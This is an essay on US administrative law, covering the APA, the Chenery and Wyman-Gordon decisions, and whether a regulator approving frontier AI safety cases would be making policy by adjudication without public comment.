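# Agency policymaking through case-by-case decisions and its use for frontier AI standards

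## Rules, orders and the approval of AI safety cases

US federal agencies make general policy in two ways. An agency can issue a rule, usually after inviting public comment, or it can decide a single case and give reasons that guide its later decisions. Lawyers call the second method policymaking by adjudication. The National Labor Relations Board (the Labor Board), which decides disputes between employers, unions and workers, has long made most of its policy this way. A regulator with the power to approve frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before release could use the same method.

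### Agencies and vague statutes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies act. It defines an agency as any federal authority except Congress, the courts and a few other bodies, such as the governments of the territories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Labor Board are both agencies.

Congress gives each agency its task by statute, often in broad words. *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making*, a teaching page from Louisiana State University, uses the example of Congress directing the FDA to stop the sale of food packed under "insanitary" conditions. That word sets no numerical limit, so officials have to decide how many insect parts a pound of butter may contain, considering both what Congress wanted and what a working dairy can manage. If they put the limit into a valid rule, it has the same force as an act of Congress. A statute on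 frontier AI would probably leave a similar gap, since "unacceptable risk" is no more precise than "insanitary".

The FDA could also fill the gap without a rule. Its officials could examine one dairy's butter, find it insanitary and explain why. Other dairies would read the explanation to learn what the agency considers insanitary. Justice Hugo Black observed in a 1969 opinion that most agencies have both a "quasi-legislative" power to make rules and a "quasi-judicial" power to decide particular controversies. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted his description in *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026), a ruling on a Labor Board order.

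### What the APA means by a rule and an order

Section 551 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that serves to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The words "or particular" include some narrow matters, such as fixing one company's future rates, but a typical rule covers everyone in a class from a certain date onwards.

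An order is an agency's final disposition "in a matter other than rule making but including licensing", and adjudication is the process that leads to an order. This statutory definition is broader than the everyday sense of adjudication as a trial between two sides. It requires neither a hearing nor an opponent, so it covers an official granting a permit at a desk.

Licensing matters most for AI. Under the same section, a licence includes a "permit, certificate, approval, registration" or other form of permission. Licensing covers granting, denying, renewing, suspending or withdrawing a licence, and attaching conditions to it. So if a regulator approves a developer's application to release a model, on condition that the developer keeps certain safeguards running, the approval and the condition are both ordinarily part of an order. The APA's public-comment procedure applies to rule making,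 so an individual approval normally needs no public comment unless the statute that creates the approval scheme requires it.

### Notice and comment

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out the procedure for most binding rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the proposal, and either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. For butter, the notice might give a draft limit per pound and cite the section of the food statute that authorizes it.

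Interested people may then submit written data, views or arguments. Dairies might send figures on what their equipment can catch, and doctors might send evidence on illness. The agency can also hold an oral hearing, but section 553 does not require one. Officials must consider the relevant material and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Courts enforce this duty and may set aside a rule if the agency leaves an important objection unanswered. The agency must normally publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect, and anyone interested may later petition to change or repeal it.

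Congress made several exceptions. The section does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to public loans, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency may also skip notice and comment for interpretative rules, general statements of policy and rules about its own organisation or procedure. It may do the same for "good cause" if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and puts its reasons in the rule. An AI regulator might well invoke good cause if a powerful model were due for release in a fortnight.

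The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), published the year after the Act passed, lists public participation in rule making among the Act's four basic purposes. The majority in *Brown-Forman* tied the procedure to accountability, reasoning that Congress lends an agency some of its own power to legislate and that public procedure keeps a check on how the agency uses it. The people who will have to live with a rule also often know things that its drafters do not, and comments are an easy way for the agency to learn them. But the procedure is slow, often taking a year or more for an important rule.

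### How a court reviews an order

The APA also covers judicial review, in sections 701 to 706, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. Other statutes provide additional ways to seek review in court. Typically, the party that lost before the agency asks a federal court to review the order, and the court relies on the agency's record instead of retrying the case.

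*Brown-Forman* illustrates the routine. The company runs a bourbon distillery in Kentucky, where some workers had begun to organise a union. Management announced a raise of $4 an hour and, a week before the union election, gave employees bottles of bourbon. The union lost 45 to 14. The Labor Board found that the company had interfered unlawfully with the workers' choice and ordered it to bargain with the union despite the result. The company asked the court to review the order, and the Board asked the court to enforce it.

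The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's factual findings, meaning evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". The court conceded that this is "not a high threshold", and the Board met it easily, partly because managers had discussed their motives by email. On questions of law, the Sixth Circuit used its own independent judgment to decide whether the Board had stayed within its statutory authority, as the Supreme Court has required since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts also check that the agency reached its result through reasoning.

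A court judges an order only on the grounds that the agency itself gave, so government lawyers cannot defend a weak order with a better argument at the hearing. This principle decided the distillery's case. An older Board standard might have justified the bargaining order, but the Board stated expressly that it was relying only on a newer one. The majority held that the Board had adopted the newer standard improperly, which left the order without a valid basis.

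The court then refused to enforce the order and sent the matter back to the agency (a remand), as courts usually do when an order is bad. Although only part of the remedy had failed, the judges returned the whole order so that the Board could start afresh. On remand, an agency may sometimes reach the same result if it can find lawful grounds for it.

A court reviewing an AI approval would probably give the regulator considerable deference on technical findings, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but decide for itself how much freedom Congress had given the regulator to define "safe enough". It would uphold or reject the approval based on the regulator's written reasons.

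### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the idea formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965. Older safety regulation mostly prescribed what engineers should build. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its makers show otherwise. Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail now require a safety case for a licence to build or operate.

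*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as at least a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, because its abilities fall short of "red lines". The evidence includes a record of how experts chose the red lines, test results, and a report from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave.

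The case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the developer allows a margin for one year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. If progress uses up the margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough for a real system.

Even in this small example, the figure of one in ten million is a policy choice, and a statute that refers only to "unacceptable risk" would not supply it. Someone must also decide where the red lines fall, how many tests are enough and whether a year's margin is too short.

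Specialists also disagree about more basic things. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to argue from tests on a finished model, whereas in aerospace, confidence comes from careful engineering decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. A regulator that accepted a case based only on tests of the finished model would be taking a side in that dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

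An agency also could not simply borrow settled practice from industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

### The question a first approval raises

Instead of approving safety cases, a regulator could write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that neither is better in general. Safety cases suit a field in which experts are unsure what works, a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge, and rules go out of date quickly. Frontier AI plausibly meets all three conditions.

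The drawbacks concern openness and consistency. Rules are usually public and fairly short, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and its approval depends heavily on the regulator's judgment. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators explain their individual decisions to help outsiders. That is sensible advice, but explained decisions also form agency precedent, because the agency must follow, distinguish or openly abandon the reasoning in its earlier orders.

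Suppose Congress requires approval and a regulator accepts the first safety case, publishing its reasons. Formally, it has licensed only one company. But the reasons contain a risk figure, red lines and a view of what evidence is enough, and every later applicant will build its case around them. Although the first applicant was heard, rival developers, independent researchers and the people exposed to the risk may not have been. By deciding what is safe enough in the first approval, has the regulator set a standard for everyone without hearing the public?

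The Supreme Court accepted in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), or *Chenery II*, that agencies may make some policy through orders, so the absence of public comment is not in itself a defect. Making policy this way may still reduce safety. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases depend on arguments that fit a particular system and change with it. Precedent could gradually have the same effect, even if nobody proposed it.

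### The law at the end of 2026

No US law yet requires a developer to get approval for a safety case. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes California and New York laws that require developers to publish a safety framework and assess the risks of their models. Illinois has approved a similar measure that also requires outside evaluation.

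Federal arrangements are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

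The government has sometimes gone further in practice than these documents suggest. According to CSIS, on 12 June it used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. A month later Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the MONITOR Act, a pending bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

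Informal control of this kind differs from an order that accepts a safety case under a statute and gives reasons. No regulator has issued such an order. How much policy a regulator could make through one would depend on a line of Supreme Court cases that began in the 1940s with a case about the reorganisation of a utility holding company.

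## The Chenery decisions: why agencies may choose to make policy by order

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then a year old, the job of simplifying the corporate groups that controlled America's utilities. Each utility holding company, which owned controlling shares in other companies, had to reorganise. The SEC could approve a plan only if it found it "fair and equitable" to the people affected, a phrase Congress did not define. The leading case on policymaking by order was therefore about a company that needed a regulator's approval before it could go ahead.

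### The managers' shares

Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company controlled by Christopher Chenery, filed its first reorganization plan in November 1937. The SEC rejected that plan and several later versions. It had made clear that nearly all of the new company should go to preferred stockholders, who rank ahead of common stockholders for dividends, because Federal owed them large sums in unpaid dividends. Another buyer was collecting preferred shares, and Chenery risked losing control. While the plans were before the SEC, sixteen officers and directors bought about 7.5% of the preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

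Nobody accused the managers of fraud. They reported their purchases to the SEC and openly admitted that they wanted to protect their position. No statute, regulation or court decision forbade the purchases. The SEC still refused to approve any plan that treated their shares like everyone else's. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan that required the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid plus accumulated dividends (the SEC later replaced the dividends with 4% interest). Members of the public who had bought at the same time and price could convert their shares into new stock.

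The SEC reasoned that the managers were fiduciaries, people who must put others' interests before their own, and that earlier court decisions barred them from trading in the company's shares during a reorganisation. A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, and in February 1943 the Supreme Court also rejected the order, by four votes to three. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) examined the decisions the SEC had relied on and found that they established no such duty. The SEC had claimed only to be applying existing court-made law, so the Court could not uphold the order. This decision, *Chenery I*, established the principle that a court judges an order only on the grounds the agency gave. A court decided *Brown-Forman* on that principle more than 80 years later.

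The SEC had not found that the managers exploited their position. Frankfurter stressed this in a letter to Justice Stanley Reed, one of the dissenters, three days before the decision. In his published opinion, Frankfurter went further than he needed to. He wrote that the case would have been "very different" if the SEC had first issued a general rule, and that otherwise legal transactions can be outlawed only under standards that a court, Congress or an authorised agency has prescribed.

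Frankfurter was deliberately vague about whether the SEC therefore needed a rule. In a letter of 23 January 1943 to Chief Justice Harlan Stone, he agreed that a rule would have created "a totally different situation", but thought it wiser to convey this "by innuendo", since the SEC might take anything plainer as a hint to issue one.

### The same result for new reasons

The company then asked the SEC to treat the managers' shares like the public's. In February 1945 the SEC refused. It no longer argued from old court decisions and instead relied on the Act itself and on its experience with reorganisations.

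The SEC reasoned that managers of a holding company can influence its share price because they control accounts, budgets and dividends down to the local operating companies. During a voluntary reorganisation they also draft the plan, can amend it at any time and are well placed to learn early what the SEC thinks. Managers who are also buying shares have a reason to use these powers to keep the price low while outside investors sell. The SEC accepted that Chenery's group had acted in good faith, but thought this made no difference, because investors could suffer without anyone intending it and it would be practically impossible to prove that they had not suffered.

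The appeals court reversed the SEC again, holding that the SEC needed a general rule first. In June 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Chenery II* and upheld the SEC's order.

### The argument for letting agencies choose

The managers' lawyers accepted that the SEC could write a rule against such purchases in future reorganisations. But they argued that it had to approve this plan because nothing had prohibited the purchases when the managers made them.

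Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the Court, began with the SEC's duty. Congress had told the SEC to decide whether each plan met the statutory standard, so it had to approve or reject the plan before it by order, whether or not a rule existed. If the SEC believed the plan was unfair, it could not properly approve it "merely because there was no general rule".

Murphy then conceded to the managers that an agency, unlike a court, can make new law for the future by issuing rules, so it has less reason to make law case by case. He said agencies should fill the gaps in their statutes through rules "as much as possible". But a rigid requirement to do so would leave an agency unable to act whenever a case arose before it had issued a rule. Murphy wrote that an agency must be able to decide a case without an existing rule if it could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, if it has too little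 experience of the problem to commit itself to a hard and fast rule, or if the problem is too specialised and variable for a general rule to capture.

A regulator reading its first AI safety case could plausibly face all three situations at once. The model may have an ability that nobody planned for, there will be no earlier approvals to learn from, and a safeguard that suits one system may be useless for another.

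Murphy concluded that the choice between rule and order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

The remaining objection was that the SEC was changing the consequences of purchases the managers had already made. Murphy replied that every case of first impression, meaning the first to raise a particular question, has some retroactive effect, whether in a court or an agency. A court has to weigh the harm of applying a new standard retroactively against the "mischief" of an outcome that defeats the purpose of the statute or offends established principles of law and fairness, and the order may stand if the mischief is greater.

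In this case, the managers would get their money back with interest but lose the profit and voting power they had bought the shares to gain. But if the SEC had to approve the plan, it would be rewarding purchases it thought dangerous to outside investors. Murphy wrote only that the dangers "may well" outweigh the loss. He gave no method for comparing the two, and courts have since had to develop more detailed tests.

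The Court reviewed the new standard itself deferentially. It said the standard's wisdom was "none of our concern" and asked only whether substantial evidence supported the order and whether the order was consistent with the authority Congress had granted. Because words like "fair and equitable" are so broad, the SEC would lose only if it had plainly abused its discretion. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would probably examine the limits of the agency's authority more closely.

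### Jackson's dissent

Justice Robert Jackson published his dissent in October 1947, and Frankfurter joined it. Jackson complained that the Court was upholding the same order it had rejected four years earlier, with no new evidence and no change in the statute. He also mocked Murphy's repeated appeals to the SEC's experience, since Murphy had described the problem as one the SEC had never faced. The mockery was a little unfair, because the SEC had handled many reorganisations and could know a lot about how managers behave in them without having ruled on this kind of purchase.

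His main objection is harder to answer. He argued that the SEC needed a new standard only if the Act did not already prohibit the purchases. In that case, the SEC was taking property under a law that did not exist when the owners acted.

Jackson also thought the SEC still had not made a law. In a note to its decision, it had declined to lay down a general prohibition because an inflexible one might itself be unfair, for instance to managers who had bought a few shares incidentally, so the next group of managers could not tell whether the SEC would treat them the same way. Jackson called this "administrative authoritarianism", a "power to decide without law". Frankfurter (1946) had made a similar complaint to Justice Hugo Black while the case was pending. He wrote that a judge may depart from a general rule when the circumstances call for it, but the SEC had set out general considerations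 and then pointedly refused to rest its decision on them.

Jackson objected that the order settled too little for later cases, whereas the worry about a first AI approval is that it might settle too much. He seems to have been right, since Lawson and Postell (2023) report in *Against the Chenery II “Doctrine”* that the SEC never applied its new principle in another reorganisation. The managers raised this in a final challenge in 1951 and lost.

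### How much the case decided

Law students usually learn that *Chenery II* lets an agency choose whether to make policy by rule or by order, unless a statute provides otherwise. Lawson, a law professor, and Postell, a political scientist, think this interpretation reads too much into the opinion.

Only four justices signed the *Chenery II* opinion. Justice Harold Burton agreed with the result but did not join the opinion, two justices dissented and two took no part. Only about four of the nearly sixty pages in the SEC's brief addressed whether the agency needed a rule. The vote count is less damaging than it sounds, because four was a majority of the seven justices who took part. *Chenery I* had also rested on four votes, as Frankfurter warned Jackson after reading a draft of the dissent. The Court has since reaffirmed the principle, including in *Bell Aerospace* (1974).

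Lawson and Postell also draw on the justices' private papers. They attribute the 1946 letter to Jackson, but it carries Frankfurter's initials. Murphy wrote in the 1947 opinion that "we" had not meant to require a rule, but he had dissented in 1943, and Frankfurter, who wrote the 1943 opinion, dissented in 1947. In an unpublished draft from the first case, Jackson accepted that surprise law is sometimes inevitable but insisted that citizens should have some way of learning the principles for which they will suffer. Such papers are good evidence that the Court changed course between the two cases but poor evidence of what the 1947 majority decided, because Jackson and Frankfurter were by then in the minority.

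The wording of the opinion gives Lawson and Postell more support. Murphy wrote "primarily", not "exclusively", and stated a clear preference for rules. He also justified the order as a duty under the Act. Lawson and Postell infer that an order with no rule behind it must apply the statute, which a court can review as such, and cannot create new law. But Murphy wrote that the SEC could use the case for "announcing and applying a new standard of conduct", which is hard to reconcile with that inference.

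Murphy did not have to decide whether an agency has the same freedom outside his three situations. The SEC clearly fell within them, because it had not faced the problem before and thought that a fixed rule might be unfair. A court could therefore treat the three situations as conditions without contradicting the result, and the Sixth Circuit took a narrow view of the case in *Brown-Forman*. The more natural reading is that Murphy offered them as reasons for giving agencies a choice, since he left that choice to their discretion and did not ask the SEC to show that it qualified.

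### The constitutional objection

Lawson and Postell also argue that lawmaking by order is constitutionally doubtful when it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. An agency belongs to the executive, whose own power is to carry out existing law, so any power it has to make law must come from Congress. Congress can delegate only powers it has, and it cannot impose a new burden by deciding an individual's case. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a trial, and ex post facto laws, which punish conduct retroactively. If Congress can burden people only through general laws that apply to future conduct, an agency using delegated power must do the same by issuing rules.

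They admit that the argument has weaknesses. It depends on what they take to be the original meaning of the Constitution, which current case law does not follow, and they think a litigant who relied on it directly would be "quixotic at best". They also admit that rule making does not fully meet the constitutional requirements for legislation either, because no agency rule passes through both houses of Congress. The argument does not cover most decisions about government benefits. They use it to support a presumption that, where a statute can be read either way, Congress did not let the agency make law by order.

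One of Lawson and Postell's examples is a licensing scheme in which the Drug Enforcement Administration can revoke a pharmacy's registration for filling prescriptions despite "red flags" that suggest drug abuse. They report that the agency has never published a list of these flags and develops the policy entirely through enforcement orders, which makes it hard for pharmacists to know in advance what would lead to revocation. This resembles what Jackson feared. The constitutional argument is probably weaker for an AI developer refused its first approval, because it would find it harder than an established pharmacy to show that it had lost something it already owned.

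### The case for the usual reading

Deacon (2024) gives the strongest reply in *Chenery II Revisited*, arguing that policymaking by order is the by-product of duties that few people would want to abolish. Congress may give agencies cases to decide. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions and either follow earlier ones or explain why they depart from them. Statutes inevitably leave some questions open, and an agency that decides an open question under these conditions will make policy whether it wants to or not.

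The SEC had to tell Chenery yes or no. Saying yes and giving reasons would also have made new law without a rule, by establishing that managers may buy shares during a reorganisation. Deacon therefore thinks the charge of authoritarianism was less an objection to the SEC making new law than a demand that it make new law in the managers' favour.

Deacon uses the same reasoning against the constitutional objection. Lawson and Postell accept that agencies may decide many cases, but they object to decisions based on a new principle. Such a principle affects later cases only because the agency has to explain itself and be consistent, and both duties restrain it. It would be odd if an agency could lawfully answer yes or no without reasons but acted unlawfully by giving them. A precedent is also weaker than a statute, since the next party can ask the agency to abandon it. Deacon does not claim that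 his answer is conclusive, because the two sides start from very different views of the Constitution.

The reply is most convincing for approval schemes. If a regulator may grant permission only after finding that a standard is met, the absence of a rule cannot mean automatic approval. The reply is weaker when an agency penalises someone for past conduct, because the accused can win if the law is unclear. Chenery's case fell between the two, because the plan needed approval but the purchases had not. Deacon would address the unfairness by requiring the agency to explain why it applied a new policy to the party in front of it instead of making an exception or choosing a milder remedy.

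He also doubts that courts could enforce a duty to use rules. A court might reject orders whose reasoning is too general. But how general a decision looks depends largely on how many other people share the relevant facts, which the agency does not control. An agency worried about reversal might also invent narrower reasons than its real ones. Alternatively, a court might let agencies interpret a statute in an individual case but not make new policy. But interpretation alone cannot tell an official how many feet high a fence must be to contain a dangerous animal.

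A court might instead expect the agency to pause the case and write a rule. Deacon cites a 2009 Government Accountability Office study of sixteen rules, which took about four years on average and nearly fourteen at the slowest. A four-year pause would amount to a refusal for a developer that hopes to release an AI model within months. An application may also arrive soon after Congress passes the statute, before the agency could have a rule ready.

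Deacon concludes that, unless the statute requires a rule, courts should never set aside an order merely because they think the agency should have announced its policy in one. This goes further than Murphy did, since his word "primarily" leaves judges some room to object.

None of this means that orders produce better policy, and Deacon thinks that rules may often be superior. *A Change of Policy* (Phillips 2021) argues for orders, though not for every subject. An agency deciding a case has to confront actual facts instead of hypothetical ones. It can take a small step, see what happens and quickly reverse course if the results are bad. It can also hear from outsiders by announcing the case publicly, letting them intervene or accepting amicus briefs (written arguments from non-parties). These methods would address much of the concern that the public goes unheard, but an agency may choose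 not to use them.

Phillips particularly emphasises speed. In the 1960s reformers favoured rules partly because making policy through cases seemed "glacially slow". Courts, presidents and Congress then added so many requirements to rule making that orders now often seem faster.

Phillips mistakenly describes *Chenery II* as a ruling on what the APA permits. The SEC made its order in February 1945, the year before Congress passed the APA, and Justice Black later observed that the case had not involved the Act. Defenders of the usual reading can cite Deacon's point that Congress, while developing the APA, did not adopt a proposal before it to declare a preference for rule making. But the Act defined rules and orders separately and required a public procedure for most binding rules. *Chenery II* could not settle how an agency's freedom to choose fits with those definitions. The Supreme Court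 took up that question in 1969, after the Labor Board announced a policy in one case and declined to apply it there.

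## Wyman-Gordon: a standard announced in a case but not applied in it

In the mid-1960s, unions that had lost elections at Excelsior Underwear and one other company asked the Labor Board to set the results aside. Management had sent the workers a campaign letter, then refused to give the unions the names and addresses they needed to answer it. In earlier cases the Board had declined to make employers hand over this information.

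The Board thought the question affected many more employers than the two companies involved, so it invited outside groups to file briefs and join the oral argument. Two national employers' associations and six unions took part, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court argument in *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Company* (1969). In February 1966 the Board announced a requirement for "all election cases". The employer must file a list of eligible voters' names and addresses within seven days after an official orders or approves an election, and the official then gives the list to every party. If the employer doesn't file it, the Board can set the election aside. The Board mainly wanted workers to hear the arguments for a union as well as those against.

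But the Board applied the requirement only to elections ordered or agreed to more than 30 days after its decision. It let the results at Excelsior and the other company stand, so the employers won their cases even though the Board had accepted the unions' argument. A standard that an agency announces in one case but applies only to later ones is a prospective-only standard.

### The order to Wyman-Gordon

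Five months later the Boilermakers' union asked to represent about 1,750 production and maintenance workers at the Wyman-Gordon Company's three plants in Massachusetts. The Steelworkers also sought to represent them. The Board's regional office ordered an election and told the company to file a list, citing *Excelsior*. The acting regional director refused to consider the company's argument that the requirement was wrong, because the Board had already rejected such arguments and its ruling was binding. The Board declined to review that decision.

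Wyman-Gordon offered the names but not the addresses. The election went ahead, and 903 workers voted against any union, 555 for the Steelworkers and 226 for the Boilermakers. The regional director threw out the result because of the missing list and ordered a new election. The company again refused to provide the list, so the Board issued a subpoena and asked a federal court to enforce it.

The trial court did so, but the company won its appeal to the First Circuit in *Wyman-Gordon Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1968). Chief Judge Aldrich saw little wrong with the requirement itself, but he objected that the Board had decided *Excelsior* one way and used it to "lay down a future rule the other way". He reasoned that, to the extent that the Board was not deciding a case, it had ignored the procedure Congress had told it to follow.

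The Board might have avoided notice and comment under the APA's exception for procedural rules. Judge Coffin, dissenting, thought the requirement was procedural, because supplying addresses is almost no burden on an employer and resembles posting an election notice. Aldrich replied that the list helped unions campaign. He thought requiring it differed only in degree from making an employer lend them a hall or a printing press.

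### Four opinions

Other appeals courts had approved the *Excelsior* requirement, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the conflict. Justice Abe Fortas wrote for a plurality of four of the nine justices, the largest group supporting the result but not a majority. He held that the Board could not replace the APA's public procedure with one "of its own invention". The Board had published nothing in the Federal Register and had notified only the organisations it selected.

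Fortas accepted that agencies form policy while deciding cases and that their decisions serve as precedents. But he objected that in *Excelsior* the Board "did not even apply the rule it made" to the only parties it had power to bind in that proceeding. He also distinguished a precedent, which indicates what an agency will probably do, from a rule that people must obey "without more". Wyman-Gordon still lost because the regional office had directed the company itself to file a list, and Fortas considered that direction a valid order even though it cited *Excelsior*.

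Justice Black, joined by two other justices, thought the Board had done nothing wrong. The unions in *Excelsior* had asked it to overturn two elections because the employers withheld the lists, and it had to rule on that request. The Board agreed with the unions about disclosure but refused to overturn the elections, because it thought it unfair to penalise companies that had relied on its earlier decisions. Black saw the new requirement as simply part of the Board's explanation for that ruling.

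Justices William O. Douglas and John Marshall Harlan dissented and would have let the company withhold its employees' addresses. Douglas worried mainly about what an agency misses when it hears only from people it has chosen. He gave the example of a hearing on proposed federal rules for the location and design of freeways. Every state governor came or sent someone, and officials revised the rules as a result. Harlan relied more on the words "future effect" in the APA's definition of a rule. He thought a requirement that would start in 30 days and did not apply to the parties plainly fit that definition.

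The votes divide differently on the two questions:

| Justices | Did the Board adopt the *Excelsior* standard validly? | Must Wyman-Gordon supply the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Fortas, Warren, Stewart, White | No | Yes |
| Black, Brennan, Marshall | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas, Harlan | No | No |
| **Total** | **6 no, 3 yes** | **7 yes, 2 no** |

Only Fortas's group was in both the majority that thought the standard invalid and the majority that enforced the order. Its view that a direct order is enough even if the standard behind it is invalid had just four votes. Black objected that this would free the Board from "all judicial control" over its procedure, and said he would not enforce a requirement that an agency had adopted illegally. The dissenters agreed with him on that point. So six justices thought the standard invalid, and five thought that an order could not rest on an invalid standard.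 Together, those views would have meant a win for the company, but only the two dissenters held both, so it lost by seven votes to two.

### Whether Excelsior was a real adjudication

Black's account of *Excelsior* is persuasive but incomplete. The dispute was not a pretext for the Board to legislate, and the lists were its main issue. Courts, too, sometimes announce a rule and decline to apply it against the parties in the case. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, arguing for the Board, reminded the justices that they had done this in *England v. Louisiana State Board of Medical Examiners*.

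Black also objected on practical grounds that an agency cannot know whether applying a new standard to the parties would be fair until it has heard the whole case. If it then decides that it would be unfair, the plurality's approach forces it either to start again with a public rulemaking or to apply the standard anyway to avoid wasting its work. The company's lawyer, Quentin Young, admitted to the Supreme Court that he would have had a "very much more difficult time" if the Board had applied the requirement to Excelsior. The Board's legal position would apparently have been stronger if it had punished an employer for following existing policy.

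Harlan thought the Board should start again. An agency spares the parties because the change breaks too sharply with what people had understood, and the public most needs to be heard on a change that large. Leahy (1969), in *Rule-Making and Adjudication in Administrative Policy Making*, answers the comparison with courts by noting that the APA ties adjudication to the making of an order. He sees this as a possible limit on agencies that courts do not share. He also recalls Murphy's point in *Chenery II* that agencies, unlike courts, can issue rules.

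Harlan and Leahy have the stronger argument, mainly because the Board did not need the new requirement to decide *Excelsior*. It could have let the election results stand because the employers had followed existing policy, and opened a public proceeding on whether to change that policy. The words "future effect" are not enough on their own, because every reasoned order has some effect on later cases, and a very literal reading would turn all precedents into rules.

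### What the condemnation achieved

The Board seems to have lost nothing if it can still get a list by ordering each employer to supply one. Harlan asked how an agency would ever force people to obey an invalid rule, other than by such orders.

Fortas's plurality opinion did reject Griswold's argument that after *Excelsior* all employers had a legal duty to supply lists, whether or not anyone had ordered them to. An employer therefore had no such duty without an individual order. But Griswold knew of no attempt by the Board to enforce the requirement without one. Regional officials have to arrange each election anyway, so adding a sentence about the list is little trouble.

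Leahy read Wyman-Gordon to mean that the Board could not have thrown out the election if the regional office had forgotten to mention the list. The same would apply to other requirements the Board had announced in cases, such as its ban on speeches to assembled workers on company time in the last 24 hours before a vote. He expected the burden to grow, since officials would have to write every requirement into every order, and thought the Board might find it simpler to issue rules.

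That incentive seems to have been weak. Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026) reports that the Board has rarely made policy by rule. Some of the Board's recent standards have again applied only to future cases. One of them bans "captive audience" meetings, where employers require workers to listen to the employer's views on unions. *Brown-Forman* appears to be the first appeals court decision since 1968 to refuse to apply a Board precedent because the Board had changed policy through a case.

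The plurality's condemnation would have achieved more if the plurality had acted on it. If *Excelsior* bound nobody, the acting regional director was wrong to feel bound by it, and Wyman-Gordon was entitled to an answer on the merits. Harlan thought *Chenery I* required the Court to send the case back because the Board's ground for its order was invalid. He added that, without a new rulemaking, the Board should have to follow its older decisions, which did not require lists.

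Fortas called a remand "an idle and useless formality" and said that *Chenery I* did not turn judicial review into "a ping-pong game". In *Chenery I* the SEC had applied the wrong standard to complicated facts, whereas in *Wyman-Gordon* there was no doubt what the Board would do. Leahy defends Fortas, arguing that the Court was not inventing reasons for the agency, since the Board had published its reasons for requiring lists when it decided *Excelsior* and would presumably have repeated them.

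Fortas was probably right about the outcome. The Board had applied the requirement consistently for three years, and in *Excelsior* it had already rejected the argument that unions should get lists only when they had no other way of reaching workers. But Wyman-Gordon had arguments specific to its case. Young told the justices that a directory in the Worcester public library identified the company's employees, and that another employer, Teledyne, had offered to pay the American Arbitration Association to mail the union's literature to its workers. An official free to consider such alternatives might have accepted one. The official who issued the order had instead treated the Board's standard as binding, and the plurality enforced the order despite holding that the standard bound nobody.

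### Having something to lose

Fortas never explained why applying a standard to a party should matter so much. *The Trouble with Policing Adjudicatory Rulemaking* (Shahriari-Parsa 2026) suggests a reason. Public comment protects rulemaking from careless or one-sided decisions, and in adjudication the main protection is a contest between opponents. That protection weakens if the standard will apply only to other people, because the parties have no concrete stake in it. Wyman-Gordon had a stake, since it would have to give up the addresses if it lost. Shahriari-Parsa, a government lawyer who works on labor enforcement, therefore proposes that an agency may announce a standard in a case only if it also applies the standard there. The agency could satisfy this rule by using the standard as a second ground for a result it could have reached anyway.

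This explains the lack of an appeal in *Excelsior* better than it explains any weakness in the argument before the Board. While the case was pending, the employers did not know whether they would keep their election victories, so they had good reason to fight until the Board ruled in their favour. One justice observed at the hearing that the Board had prevented review of its opinion in that case by writing for the unions but deciding for the employer. Young said that refusing to comply was the only way his client could test the requirement.

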